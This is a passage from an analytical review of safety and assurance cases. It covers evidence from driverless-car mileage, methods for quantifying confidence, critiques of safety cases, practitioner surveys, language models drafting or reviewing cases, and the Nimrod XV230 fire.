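Waymo combines the miles driven by all its software versions. It argues that separating the miles by version would leave too little data for each, and that the newest miles carry the most weight because the fleet has grown so fast. Combining them is reasonable for judging the service as a whole, but an authority deciding whether to allow the next update needs to know about that update. If a faulty release doubled the rate of injury crashes for 5 million miles before engineers withdrew it, it would add three or four crashes to a total of 183, too few to notice in the combined figures.

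The strictest response would be to discard the old record after every update. A company would then need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that the new version causes such crashes no more often than human drivers do. Waymo's cars drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so its whole fleet could cover that distance in just under four weeks. A company with 50 cars, each driving 150 miles a day, would need more than five years.

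That would be excessive for many updates. If the developer can show that the passenger screen is separate from the braking system, the old record on braking probably still applies after a change to the screen. But a retrained vision system could change how the car responds to almost anything. The developer therefore has to argue how much of the old record still applies, and the authority has to judge that argument as it would any other part of the case.

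Conservative Bayesian inference can give old evidence partial weight. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a vehicle moves to an area with fewer adverse situations. The assessor begins with 80 per cent confidence in a very low failure rate and 90 per cent confidence that the vehicle is no worse in the new area. After 200 clean scenarios in the new area, confidence in the low rate is 84.4 per cent. Adding a thousand earlier clean scenarios from the old area raises it to about 89.9 per cent. More old evidence would add little, because the assessor's initial beliefs limit how much it can help.

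A move to harder conditions is more worrying than the example's move to easier ones, and a mileage total may not show it. None of Waymo's five service areas has much snow, so 271 million miles provide almost no direct evidence about driving in snow. Even without snow, the human injury-crash rate in Waymo's benchmarks ranges from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in cities Waymo has not yet entered.

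In California, heavy driverless trucks need a million test miles before commercial deployment, and up to 400,000 of those can come from other jurisdictions, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. A fixed allowance is easy to administer, but it counts miles on an empty desert highway the same as miles in heavy traffic.

### Near misses and minor events

Serious crashes are so rare that developers and regulators also look at more frequent events, such as hard braking, minor contacts and disengagements, in which a test driver takes control from the software. If an event is a hundred times as common as a serious crash, about a hundredth of the distance is enough to bound its rate with the same relative precision. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reported that 6.1 million miles with trained test drivers were enough to detect moderate or large differences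 in minor collisions, but that serious collisions would require many more miles. California now requires data on hard braking, system failures and vehicles that become stuck.

These events are most useful as warnings. If hard braking doubles in the week after an update, engineers can investigate before anyone is hurt. Zhao, Robu and colleagues studied the trend in disengagements for a similar purpose, and also studied conservative Bayesian inference from road tests.

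A falling count is harder to interpret. Disengagements become rarer if the software improves, but also if the company moves its tests to easier roads or tells its drivers to wait longer before they intervene. Hard braking may become rarer because the car predicts hazards better, or because it no longer detects some of them, such as pedestrians, and so does not brake for them.

It is also unsafe to estimate serious events from minor ones using a fixed ratio. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers has about 18 injury crashes for every crash with a serious injury or death. If the same ratio held for Waymo's cars, their 183 injury crashes would have included about ten serious ones, but there were three. The human ratio overestimates the danger in this case. It would underestimate the danger of a machine that avoids small bumps but occasionally fails to see a person while driving at full speed, and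 nobody could detect the error from the minor events alone.

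## Combining unlike evidence into one judgement of confidence

An authority may receive a proof about one component, simulator results, a few hundred track tests and six months of operating records, all for the same system. It has to decide whether together they justify enough confidence in the main claim. Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate that confidence, but the results depend heavily on whether different pieces of evidence could be wrong for the same reason, which developers rarely know.

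### Failure rates and confidence

"This drone has at most one collision in 10,000 hours" is a claim about a failure rate. Confidence is how strongly an assessor believes the claim. An assessor who is 90 per cent confident thinks there is one chance in ten that the claim is false, in which case the drone may be far more dangerous.

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives a formula for including that doubt in an estimate of risk. The assessor multiplies the risk if the argument is right by the confidence that it is right, multiplies the risk if it is wrong by the remaining doubt, and adds the two. Suppose the drone has one collision in 10,000 hours if the argument is right and one in 100 hours if it is wrong. With 90 per cent confidence in the argument, the expected rate is 0.9 × 1/10,000 + 0.1 × 1/100, or about one collision in 920 hours.

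Nearly all of that risk comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. If engineers made the drone ten times safer in the case where the argument is right, the expected rate would improve only to one collision in 990 hours. Evidence that justified 99 per cent confidence in the original claim would improve it to about one in 5,000 hours.

Confidence that a system has no faults can also reduce the testing a developer needs. Rushby suggests that early nuclear regulators in effect presumed that a protection system had faults, and so required tests showing that it would fail less than once in 1,000 demands. If they had been 90 per cent confident that the system had no faults, tests showing less than one failure in 100 demands would have been enough, because a 0.1 chance of faults multiplied by a 1/100 chance of failure per demand is 1/1,000.

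### Three ways to pass confidence up an argument

Most methods start at the bottom of the argument, where assessors give each item of evidence a number, and work up to the main claim.

In a Bayesian network, each node represents something uncertain, and arrows show which nodes affect others. Assessors supply starting probabilities, and a table of conditional probabilities for each node that depends on others. Software then uses Bayes' theorem to calculate how evidence about one node changes the probabilities of the others. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a program and the oracle that judges its tests. Engineers derive both from the same specification, so a mistake in it can make both wrong. With the example's inputs, an incorrect program has a 6 per cent chance of passing its tests if the specification is correct, but a 30 per cent chance if it is not, because the oracle is then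 probably wrong too.

With those inputs, an incorrect program has about a 14 per cent chance of passing overall. This falls to about 8 per cent if engineers first check that the specification is easy to test against. The published results are 33 and 13 per cent, but 33 cannot be right, because no entry in the table gives an incorrect program more than a 30 per cent chance. Bloomfield and Rushby say they "plucked" the inputs "from the air" and care more about how the parts affect each other than about the values.

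Dempster-Shafer theory lets an assessor leave some belief uncommitted. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reproduce an example in which two sources support a claim that a hazard is sufficiently rare:

| Source | For the claim | Against | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis of how faults combine | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
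| Test results | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Both combined | 0.815 | 0.111 | 0.074 |

To combine them, the assessor multiplies each entry from one source by each entry from the other. The products count towards the claim when both sources support it, or when one supports it and the other is uncommitted, and these add up to 0.35 + 0.21 + 0.10 = 0.66. Pairs in which the sources contradict each other add up to 0.19. The assessor discards these and divides 0.66 by the remaining 0.81, which gives 0.815. The rule assumes that the sources are independent, and researchers have proposed many alternatives to it.

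Subjective logic also divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. It represents each opinion as a probability distribution that widens as uncertainty increases. To get from a subclaim to the claim above it, the assessor also needs opinions about how likely the upper claim is if the subclaim is true and if it is false. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) applies this to a whole argument. Reducing belief in one assumption reduced confidence in the main claim. Even with full confidence in all the evidence, some uncertainty about the main claim remained because the links between claims were uncertain.

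One of the paper's test cases is labelled "full uncertainty", although its numbers represent total disbelief. The theory is useful largely because it distinguishes between the two. An assessor who knows nothing about an assumption should ask for evidence, while one who is sure it is false should reject the argument.

### How dependence changes the result

Suppose a main claim needs ten subclaims to be true, and assessors are 95 per cent confident in each. If the subclaims are independent, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. If nobody knows how they depend on each other, confidence in the main claim could be anywhere from 50 to 95 per cent. It is lowest if no two subclaims can be false together, because the ten 5 per cent doubts then add up to 50 per cent. It is highest if the subclaims are always either all true or all false.

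With twenty such subclaims, the guaranteed confidence falls to zero, and Graydon and Holloway point out that a real argument may have thousands of reasoning steps. To guarantee 95 per cent confidence in a claim with ten subclaims, a developer would need 99.5 per cent confidence in each, which few kinds of evidence can justify.

Suppose a developer has two separate arguments for the same claim, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If they are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1 per cent. If they share a flaw, it could be as high as 10 per cent, and the second argument would then add nothing. Even a 2 per cent chance of a flaw that defeats both arguments raises the chance that both are wrong from 1 per cent to about 2.7 per cent, if their other flaws are independent.

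Bloomfield and Rushby show how much the choice of calculation matters by applying several calculations to the same three subclaims, held with 90, 85 and 80 per cent confidence.

| How the subclaims relate to the main claim | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|
| All are necessary, and their dependence is unknown | At least 55% |
| All are necessary and independent | 61% |
| All are necessary, and each builds on the one before | 76% |
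| Each covers a separate share of the risk (50, 30 and 20 per cent) | 86.5% |
| Each supports the whole claim, but their doubts overlap fully | 90% |
| Each supports the whole claim independently | 99.7% |

When steps build on each other, the calculation uses revised figures for the later steps, because success at one step can make success at the next more likely.

The figure of 86.5 per cent is an average weighted by risk. It is the right confidence in the main claim if only one of the three situations will ever arise and the weights are the chances of each. But a drone in service will probably meet all three. The main claim is then true only if all three subclaims are, so confidence in it cannot exceed 80 per cent, the confidence in the weakest subclaim.

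*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* examines a claim that a developer would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week of a new kind of cyber attack. The claim depended on detecting the attack, revising the safety case and taking the system offline, and assessors gave these steps 48, 81 and 56 per cent confidence. If the dependence between the steps is treated as unknown, the guaranteed minimum confidence in the claim is zero. Multiplying the estimates gives about 22 per cent, and Bloomfield and Rushby argue that multiplication is correct here because each estimate already assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

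### Two lines of support

Some regulators ask for a second, independent argument, as in the higher levels of the British draft rule for air traffic software. Like separately written versions of a program, separate arguments can fail together if they rely on the same mistaken assumption.

In 2007, Littlewood and Wright used a Bayesian network to study how testing and formal verification together support confidence in an idealised system. Graydon and Holloway describe the work as exploring how much confidence a second type of evidence adds, and note that Littlewood and Wright did not propose it as a general way to assess safety arguments. A Bayesian network suits the question because it can include a common cause of error, such as a faulty specification that misleads both the testers and the people writing the proof.

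Bloomfield and Rushby handle dependence between two lines of evidence by adding a separate claim that they are diverse enough. In one example, testing gives 95 per cent confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and automated analysis of the code gives 90 per cent. If the two are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5 per cent. The assessors are 90 per cent confident of that independence, so the method multiplies 99.5 per cent by 90 per cent to give an overall confidence of 89.5 per cent.

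This is lower than the confidence from testing alone, which makes little sense. If testing and analysis share a flaw, the analysis may add nothing, but the tests still justify 95 per cent confidence. This way of combining the evidence treats doubt about independence as doubt about the conclusion. An assessor would do better to report a range from 95 to 99.5 per cent and explain what determines where the answer falls within it.

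It is more informative to work out which faults each method can detect, an approach Bloomfield and Rushby also favour. Certain unit tests reliably find some classes of fault, and a suitable analysis tool may find others. The survey drone's developer might have camera tests and simulations that both show the drone detecting people. If everyone in both was standing and wearing an orange vest, neither would reveal that the camera misses people lying in the grass.

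### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

Graydon and Holloway, of NASA, examined twelve proposed techniques from fifteen papers. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or related methods, and one used weighted averages. They looked for evidence that each technique gives trustworthy results, tried to reproduce its proposers' example, and then altered the example to see whether the result became implausible. They kept the original weights and rules where they could, to make it harder to accuse them of misapplying the technique.

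They found very little evidence that the techniques work. One team calibrated its technique on the judgements of 31 master's students and used the same data to assess it. Another presented its technique to 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed that it would make assessments more accurate. The other proposers offered no empirical assessment.

Nine of the twelve techniques produced implausible results. The other three had no worked example that Graydon and Holloway could reproduce or usefully alter. In one counterexample, an argument covers 21 hazards with good evidence for each, and the technique gives the main claim a belief of 0.801. When Graydon and Holloway replaced the evidence for one hazard with strongly unfavourable evidence (0.05 for and 0.90 against), belief in the main claim fell only to 0.765, and the technique still accepted the argument.

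They next relabelled 19 of the hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, and report that belief fell to 0.079. That figure appears to be a mistake, because it comes from dividing a total for three hazards by 21. The technique's formula gives 0.555. A fall from 0.765 to 0.555 is still too large for a change of labels, but both versions would probably be acceptable under the technique, so this counterexample is weaker than they claimed.

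With another technique, when confidence that the list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9 per cent to 0.1 per cent, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0 per cent to 86.4 per cent. Assessors using a third technique checked whether different people had written and checked the hazard log, whether records showed who attended the workshops, and whether there was information about their competence. Two engineers known to be incompetent could get the highest score, because the technique required only that this information exist, not that it show they were competent.

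Graydon and Holloway considered several replies. One is that a technique might be accurate in ordinary cases and fail only in extreme ones, but showing this would take experiments or historical studies. Another is that a systematic method might be better than unaided judgement, but such a method can be systematically wrong, and people may trust a number more than an equally uncertain description. They proposed three tests: different analysts should reach similar results for the same argument, different acceptable arguments for the same system should get similar scores, and systems with higher scores should have fewer accidents.

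Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of the counterexamples arise because the techniques calculate confidence before anyone has checked that the argument is sound. In their method, reviewers would already have rejected an argument with a subclaim that was probably false. They also multiply by confidence that the hazard list is complete, so if reviewers distrust the list, their confidence in safety falls close to zero.

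This answers the objection about hazard lists well, but the one about hidden weaknesses only partly. Suppose reviewers accept 20 equally weighted subclaims, 19 at 99 per cent confidence and one at 80. The average is 98 per cent, which looks excellent even if the weak subclaim concerns detecting pedestrians. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the calculation to draw attention to that subclaim, but this works only if someone reads the individual figures. They checked their method against the earlier counterexamples but did not apply Graydon and Holloway's three tests.

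### Judging the argument before calculating

The alternative is to judge an argument by whether its steps hold and what doubts remain, without relying on an overall score. This is the main approach in Assurance 2.0, the method of building and checking cases described earlier. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) cites the Assurance 2.0 position that no single measurement can capture confidence. Reviewers check the logic and evidence and deal with defeaters before they calculate anything. According to *Confidence Measures*, a set of slides on the method, assessors can then use the numbers to find weak parts of an argument, compare arguments and examine residual risks, but not to decide whether to accept the case.

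Bloomfield and Rushby use historical cases to show both the value and the danger of numbers. People interpreted "fair chance" differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion, which contributed to its failure. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates that were too low, although engineers had serious concerns about the shuttle's O-ring seals in cold weather.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a measure of how well an item of evidence separates a true claim from a false one. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, minus its probability if the claim is false, divided by the sum of the two. Suppose the survey drone's camera detects everyone in a series of tests, but everyone is standing and wearing an orange vest. An assessor might judge this result 99 per cent likely if the camera can detect anyone in the field, and 90 per cent likely if it cannot.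 The measure is then 0.05. If the tests had included people in green lying in the grass, the two probabilities might be 95 and 10 per cent, and the measure would be 0.81. In most cases, Bloomfield and Rushby would accept ratings such as low, medium and high, since the main benefit comes from making the comparison.

Reviewers also list the remaining doubts and classify the risk each one poses. Minor risks may remain if there are few enough of them. For example, ten unresolved warnings from a code analysis tool might be acceptable when a hundred would not. Some risks are negligible however often they occur. These classifications are still judgements, but another reviewer can dispute a particular entry in the list much more easily than a single percentage.

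Assurance 2.0's earlier method of calculating confidence either multiplied the confidence in all the subclaims or added up the doubts about them. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend this for general use, because it always gave very low confidence in large arguments and took little account of the argument itself. In their December 2025 method, the calculation for each step depends on how its subclaims relate to each other.

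Researchers still disagree about which mathematics to use. The 2026 work on subjective logic carries disbelief and uncertainty through the whole argument. Bloomfield and Rushby think this is a poor fit for Assurance 2.0 because it mixes an argument's strength with its soundness. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* used Assurance 2.0 mainly for comparisons, since many practitioners doubt that anyone can reliably calculate an absolute level of confidence. It left open whether even the comparisons are worth the effort.

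### What a licensing officer can do with the result

Graydon and Holloway complain that few of the techniques specify what to do with the final figure. If a calculation gives 80 per cent, a reader cannot tell whether that is too little, just enough or plenty. An authority that uses such figures should set its threshold before it sees the result and require the developer to show which assumptions about dependence produced that result.

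When one subclaim is much weaker than the rest, the officer can demand more evidence about it. More evidence about a single subclaim helps little when the doubt is spread across many. If the main claim needs ten independent subclaims, each held with 95 per cent confidence, raising one to 99 per cent increases confidence in the main claim only from 60 to 62 per cent. In that case, the officer should ask for evidence about the whole system, such as supervised operation, or for a simpler design with fewer necessary subclaims.

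If a developer offers two arguments, each with a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the officer should assume that the combined doubt is still 10 per cent until the developer shows that the arguments are independent. The developer could list the sensors, data, software, specifications and people that the arguments share. If the developer cannot rule out a serious shared flaw, the officer should give no credit for the second argument.

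Narrowing the operating limits works when the doubt is confined to particular conditions. If assessors are 98 per cent confident that the survey drone detects people in daylight but only 80 per cent confident at dusk, the officer can license it for daylight only. An average of the two figures would not show why the licence excludes dusk.

The officer should refuse the licence if a necessary subclaim lacks adequate support, or if neither further evidence nor narrower limits can resolve a significant doubt. A high overall score should not change that decision, because controlling other hazards well does not reduce the risk from an uncontrolled one.

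## Experiments and interviews on how people build and judge cases

A licensing officer can act on a weak subclaim only if somebody notices the weakness. The best-known objection to dependability cases is that their writers have a reason not to notice weaknesses. Another is that reviewers have no reliable way to judge the cases. Both objections are partly about human behaviour, so researchers could test them, but so far they have done much less testing than the importance of the question warrants.

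### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued against safety cases for many years. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) limits the term to arguments that a system is safe, and calls the broader category assurance cases. She objects to asking anyone to argue that a system is safe.

The slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* state that anyone can find an argument, and some evidence, for the safety of even a dangerous system. They also warn of confirmation bias, because people whose goal is to prove safety concentrate on evidence that supports it. An engineer who sets out to show that a drone is safe will collect successful flights and may never look for the conditions in which it would hit someone. If the case omits those conditions, a reviewer could check every step of the argument without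 discovering that a hazard is missing.

Leveson concludes that certifiers should not rely on an argument for safety. She recommends that engineers start with the accidents they want to prevent and work out how each could happen. Her method, STPA, treats a system as a set of controllers, which can include software, operators and managers. Analysts identify the limits that each controller must enforce, such as a minimum distance from people, and then look for ways it could fail to do so. This can reveal accidents that happen even when every component works as its designers intended, because the components interact dangerously or the requirements contain a mistake.

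Leveson's main example is an assessment of whether a new American missile defence system could launch by accident. The analysts, who were not advocates for the system, found so many ways this could happen that testing and deployment stopped for six months. In many of these scenarios no component had failed. The example shows that people looking for danger can find a great deal of it in a system that others thought was nearly ready. But Leveson was reporting on her own method, and no second team was asked to build a safety case for the same system, so we can't tell what a safety case would have missed.

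Hazard analysis does not remove the need for an argument. Someone still has to judge whether the analysts found enough of the hazards and whether the engineers dealt with them properly, and an authority will want reasons for both judgments. A developer could use STPA, a hazard analysis method, and cite the results in a dependability case. The disagreement is about whether the analysis or the argument comes first, and who does it.

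Many supporters of safety cases accept that confirmation bias is a problem. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that producing a case free of it is extremely difficult or even impossible. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins also consider the criticism credible, although they reject others, such as the complaint that developers write cases only at the end of a project. All three work at the University of York, where much of the method originated, so they had little to gain from accepting this criticism.

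### Replies to the objection

One reply is to make developers look for defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) quotes an engineer whose company had written a safety case for every release of its product. When the engineers started to doubt their own arguments systematically, they found about 25 problems they had not seen before, about 12 of them hard to fix. Leveson could fairly cite this as support, since writing several ordinary safety cases had revealed none of these problems. The account also suggests that looking for defeaters works, though it is one engineer's recollection, and another kind of review might have found the same problems.

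Looking for defeaters in an existing argument may not reveal what the argument leaves out. The survey drone's case claims only that the drone will not strike a person, so someone checking it claim by claim would have no particular reason to think of a battery fire in dry grass. A separate team that starts from the drone and the field is more likely to think of it. Rushby makes this search for hazards part of the case, because the developer has to show that its hazard analysis was complete and effective. Conventional standards also use independence to limit bias. DO-178C requires people independent of the developers to carry out the assurance work for 33 of the 71 objectives for the most critical aircraft software, and for 21 of the 69 at the next level down.

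The third safeguard is a sceptical regulator. Peter Wilkinson helped develop Britain's safety case rules for offshore oil and later designed Australia's offshore safety authority. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, he agrees with Leveson about confirmation bias but says this is why both countries rely so heavily on rigorous challenge by the regulator. He thinks her paper gives too little attention to the regulator's competence, status and pay. He also points out that prescriptive rules have a similar weakness, since they imply that whoever follows them will be safe.

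*Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, reports no systematic bias among assessors who work with safety cases. According to the post, some companies present the same case for the same equipment to aviation certifiers and to authorities that require a safety case. Its example of bias created by regulation is IEC 61508, a conventional standard with weak requirements for reusing software that has already been in service.

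These are the opinions of experienced people, and confirmation bias is hard to notice in oneself or one's colleagues. Leveson's own account provides a better argument for adversarial review. If people find what their goal leads them to look for, an assessor whose goal is to refute the case should find more of its faults, which would be easy to test.

### The objection from Wassyng and colleagues

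Maibaum, Wassyng and colleagues (2010), in *The Recent Trend to Assurance Cases*, focus more on the regulator than on the developer. Each developer chooses its own argument and types of evidence, so a regulator may face hundreds of cases that have little in common. Its staff then have little chance to build expertise by judging the same thing many times. They also have no objective, repeatable way to decide whether a case is good enough. The same four researchers developed this criticism in *Software Certification: Is There a Case against Safety Cases?*

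Maibaum and colleagues contrast this with civil engineering. A Canadian code for concrete buildings requires the concrete to reach a strength of at least 20 megapascals after 28 days, and specifies how to calculate the load on a footing. An inspector can measure the strength and check the calculation, and both rules rest on theory that engineers have confirmed by experiment. The code is deliberately conservative and allows for differences in engineers' skill. Maibaum and colleagues are unconvinced by the complaint that such rules hold back progress, because authorities update them often. They find it strange that people who care about safety use that complaint to argue for more freedom.

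They do like safety cases as a way to organise an argument, and accept that templates may help regulators, though probably not enough. They also object that safety cases were not designed to show that a product is effective, as American regulators require for medical devices. A dependability case avoids this problem because it can include claims about performance.

The concrete code is possible because engineers have built many concrete buildings and have a tested theory of how concrete behaves. Maibaum and colleagues call this normal design. In radical design, part of the usual method is missing because the technology is untried. They blame software engineers for avoiding normal design, which may be fair for aircraft displays or insulin pumps. But a vision system trained on millions of images is radical design whatever its engineers prefer, and nobody yet knows what its equivalent of 20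 megapascals would be. Other parts of a driverless car are more conventional, so a regulator could set measurable rules for the brakes and still require an argument about the vision system.

### Whether anyone has shown that cases work

In a study for NASA published in 2017, Rinehart and colleagues tried to establish what it would mean for assurance cases to "work". They extracted seven claims that supporters make:

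- Assurance cases succeed where they are suitable.
- They are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone.
- They allocate responsibility better than earlier practice did.
- They organise information more effectively than conventional methods.
- They deal with modern problems of certification.
- They offer an efficient route to certification.
- They are a practical and robust way to show due diligence.

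Most of these claims could be true even if cases prevented no accidents. A company might use a case to organise its documents and show due diligence while operating a dangerous product. The claim that cases succeed where suitable is also nearly circular, unless someone says in advance where they are suitable.

According to Habli and colleagues, the NASA study relied entirely on interviews and published work, and little of the published work was systematic. The study is therefore good evidence of what supporters believe. An article from KAN, a German body concerned with occupational safety standards, cites it for the view that experts generally consider assurance cases suitable for critical technology that has too little experience behind it. This is a reasonable use of the study because the claim is about expert opinion, not results.

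Habli and colleagues describe the evidence for the value of safety cases as poor, and reports of successful large projects as little more than detailed anecdotes. The reasons they give are that companies rarely publish their cases or share data, the research takes a lot of time, and few people will pay for it. They also ask whether engineers would do more good by spending the same money on other safety work, which is a harder question than whether cases do any good.

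There are few controlled experiments. The small studies of numerical confidence methods that Graydon and Holloway reviewed did not test whether an explicit argument helps people understand a case or find its faults.

Such an experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could give one group of reviewers the survey drone's evidence as an ordinary report and another group the same evidence with an explicit argument. Both versions would contain the same planted faults, such as camera tests in which everyone wore an orange vest, and the researchers would count how many faults each group found. They could also ask both groups questions about the drone to measure comprehension.

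An experiment comparing how well reviewers find faults in ordinary and structured reports would need more people than most researchers in this field manage to recruit. Suppose that half the reviewers find a particular fault in the ordinary report and 70 per cent find it in the structured one. The experiment would need about 93 reviewers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Planting several faults in each version would reduce that number, but 20 students would still be too few.

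Habli and colleagues would want more evidence than this experiment. They cite work by Graydon that turns the broad claims into testable hypotheses, for example that one form of argument is more valuable to a certain kind of reader than an alternative. They think such hypotheses leave out the type of system and the circumstances of the project, which may matter more than the form of the argument. Testing those factors would mean running the same project twice, once with a safety case and once without, and few managers would pay for that. They recommend observing real projects to see how cases change what engineers do, and comparing several explanations, including some unfavourable to safety cases.

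### Fallacies in real safety arguments

Researchers can also examine the reasoning in cases that companies have already written. Greenwell and colleagues surveyed real safety arguments and found fallacious reasoning in them. In 2006 they used this survey and general lists of fallacies to compile a taxonomy for people who write or review safety arguments but have no training in logic. Its categories include circular reasoning, unsupported assertions and the omission of key evidence.

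The survey drone could provide an example of each. Its developer would be reasoning in a circle if it trusted the camera because the drone had never reported missing anyone, since the drone cannot report people its camera misses. It would be making an unsupported assertion if it said that nobody would climb the fence and gave no reason. It would be omitting key evidence if it left out the tests with people lying in the grass, and a reviewer with only the case to read might never find out.

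The survey established that bad reasoning gets into real safety arguments, but an authority cannot use it to estimate how common this is across all industries. It is also little evidence of how dangerous the systems were, because a safe system can have a badly argued case and an argument without fallacies can still rest on a false assumption, such as one about landing gear. A list of fallacies would best address Leveson's worry if it prompted reviewers to look for missing evidence.

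### What practitioners rely on

Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had worked on assurance cases for real systems and had an average of 16 years of experience in assurance. Nine had worked on cases for the car industry, six on defence, and four each on aviation, on rail, and on mining, oil and gas, with some people in more than one group. Thirteen were in North America. Two researchers independently assigned topics to each passage of the transcripts, then met to discuss their differences.

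| How they assess or increase confidence in a case | Interviewees out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Review by colleagues or independent people | 19 |
| Defeaters | 12 |
| Checklists, often based on standards such as UL 4600 | 9 |
| Examination of each reasoning step in turn | 5 |
| Numerical methods on a real system | 2 |

All the interviewees used review, but one worried that engineers trust it too much. Review can mean anything from correcting spelling to a long argument between authors and reviewers. Only five interviewees described checking step by step whether the lower claims support the upper one, which is surprising because that is the main thing an explicit argument lets a reviewer do.

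People who used defeaters generally found them valuable, but did not know when to stop looking for them. They also disagreed about whether to leave resolved defeaters in the case. A record of past doubts may reassure an expert but alarm a manager who has never seen one. The figure of 12 out of 19 is probably higher than it would be among practitioners in general, because Diemert had already published work on arguments built around defeaters and the researchers recruited mainly through their own professional networks.

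Thirteen interviewees had a negative opinion of numerical methods. Some did not trust the results, and others did not see how to choose the inputs. One imagined telling a regulator that the company was 86 per cent confident that its system would not harm anyone, and then having to explain where the number came from. The methods can also take considerable work. One recent method, based on Dempster-Shafer theory, requires an analyst to supply four numbers for each item at the bottom of the argument and three for each claim above. A case with 500 items and claims in total would need between 1,500 and 2,000 numbers.

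The two people who had used such a method on a real system were not among the critics. One liked it, and the other's opinion was unclear. The critics could therefore be rejecting a useful method because it is unfamiliar, although Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples give them good reason to be careful.

Fourteen people used the results of these assessments to communicate with managers, customers or others with an interest in the system, while only six mentioned using them to support a decision to deploy it. Five mentioned avoiding confirmation bias. These counts may be too low, because the interviewers asked open questions and people may have forgotten to mention things they do. But if the pattern is real, many companies assess confidence in a case without using the result to decide whether to deploy the product.

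Seventeen participants said that assessing confidence had helped their past projects, and three had also seen it harm particular projects. The most common obstacles were the extra work (mentioned by 13 people) and a lack of clear guidance (12). Since the study included only people who work on assurance cases, it probably missed engineers who had tried them and given up.

Diemert and colleagues list five earlier surveys, published between 2008 and 2022 with 9 to 52 participants each, that give a similar picture. In 2008, Swedish car engineers expected safety cases to increase their workload. In 2012, practitioners in several industries rarely drew their arguments as diagrams, whereas 17 of the 19 people in the 2024 study had used a structured notation. The nine experts in *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) valued cases as a way to communicate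 but struggled to keep large ones up to date. Including the 2024 study, the six studies reached at most 152 people. They describe what practitioners do and think, so they cannot show that systems with highly rated cases are safer.

### Cases written or reviewed by language models

Language models can draft an assurance case much faster than engineers can. Habli and colleagues observe that researchers often treat manual work on safety cases as a weakness, when it may be what makes engineers understand their system better. If so, a company that has a model write the case could get a better document but have engineers who know less about the hazards. A study that only asked experts to grade the documents would miss this, so researchers should also question the engineers about the system afterwards.

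A model instructed to argue that a drone is safe has the same one-sided task that Leveson objects to giving a person. The developer can instruct another model to attack the argument, but if both models were trained on similar data, they may miss the same hazard. An authority should treat agreement between the models like agreement between two arguments that might share a flaw.

When a model reviews cases, its false-alarm rate matters as much as its detection rate. In a hypothetical case with 500 steps, 10 of them faulty, a model that detects 90 per cent of the faulty steps but also objects to 10 per cent of the sound ones will raise 58 objections, 49 of them wrong. An engineer who has to reject about five objections for every valid one may start to dismiss them all. A fair comparison would give human reviewers the same case and count misses, false alarms and hours spent for both, including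 the time needed to check the model's objections. A test with planted faults would still not measure how well the model or the reviewers notice a hazard that nobody wrote down.

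## Accidents and industry records: where safety cases failed or helped

After an accident, investigators know at least one hazard that mattered and can check how the developer dealt with it. Their reports are the most detailed evidence available about how safety arguments fail. But the reports cannot show how often such failures occur, because an aircraft with a poor safety case that never has an accident gets no inquiry, and neither does one whose safety case led engineers to remove a danger in time.

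### The fire on Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the wider causes in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In its executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, collected in a bay in the fuselage and ignited on a hot-air duct. The manufacturers had fitted the duct in about 1969, added more hot-air equipment in about 1979 and installed permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

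The Nimrod had a safety case, which military regulations had required since 2002. Preparing it took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books. BAE Systems, the successor to the aircraft's manufacturers, carried out the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence team the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

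BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the duct, was in both groups. Haddon-Cave found that at meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had finished the work, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. The ministry's team later assessed the outstanding hazards itself and classified H73 as "Tolerable". The safety case also ignored the bay's lack of a fire-suppression system.

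QinetiQ, which was supposed to provide the independent check, sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical handover meeting and later signed off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports. The ministry's team had not read them carefully. The Nimrod's analysts had recorded this hazard, whereas Leveson's main worry about safety cases is that they leave hazards out. A reviewer who read only the status of each hazard would have seen that the work was unfinished.

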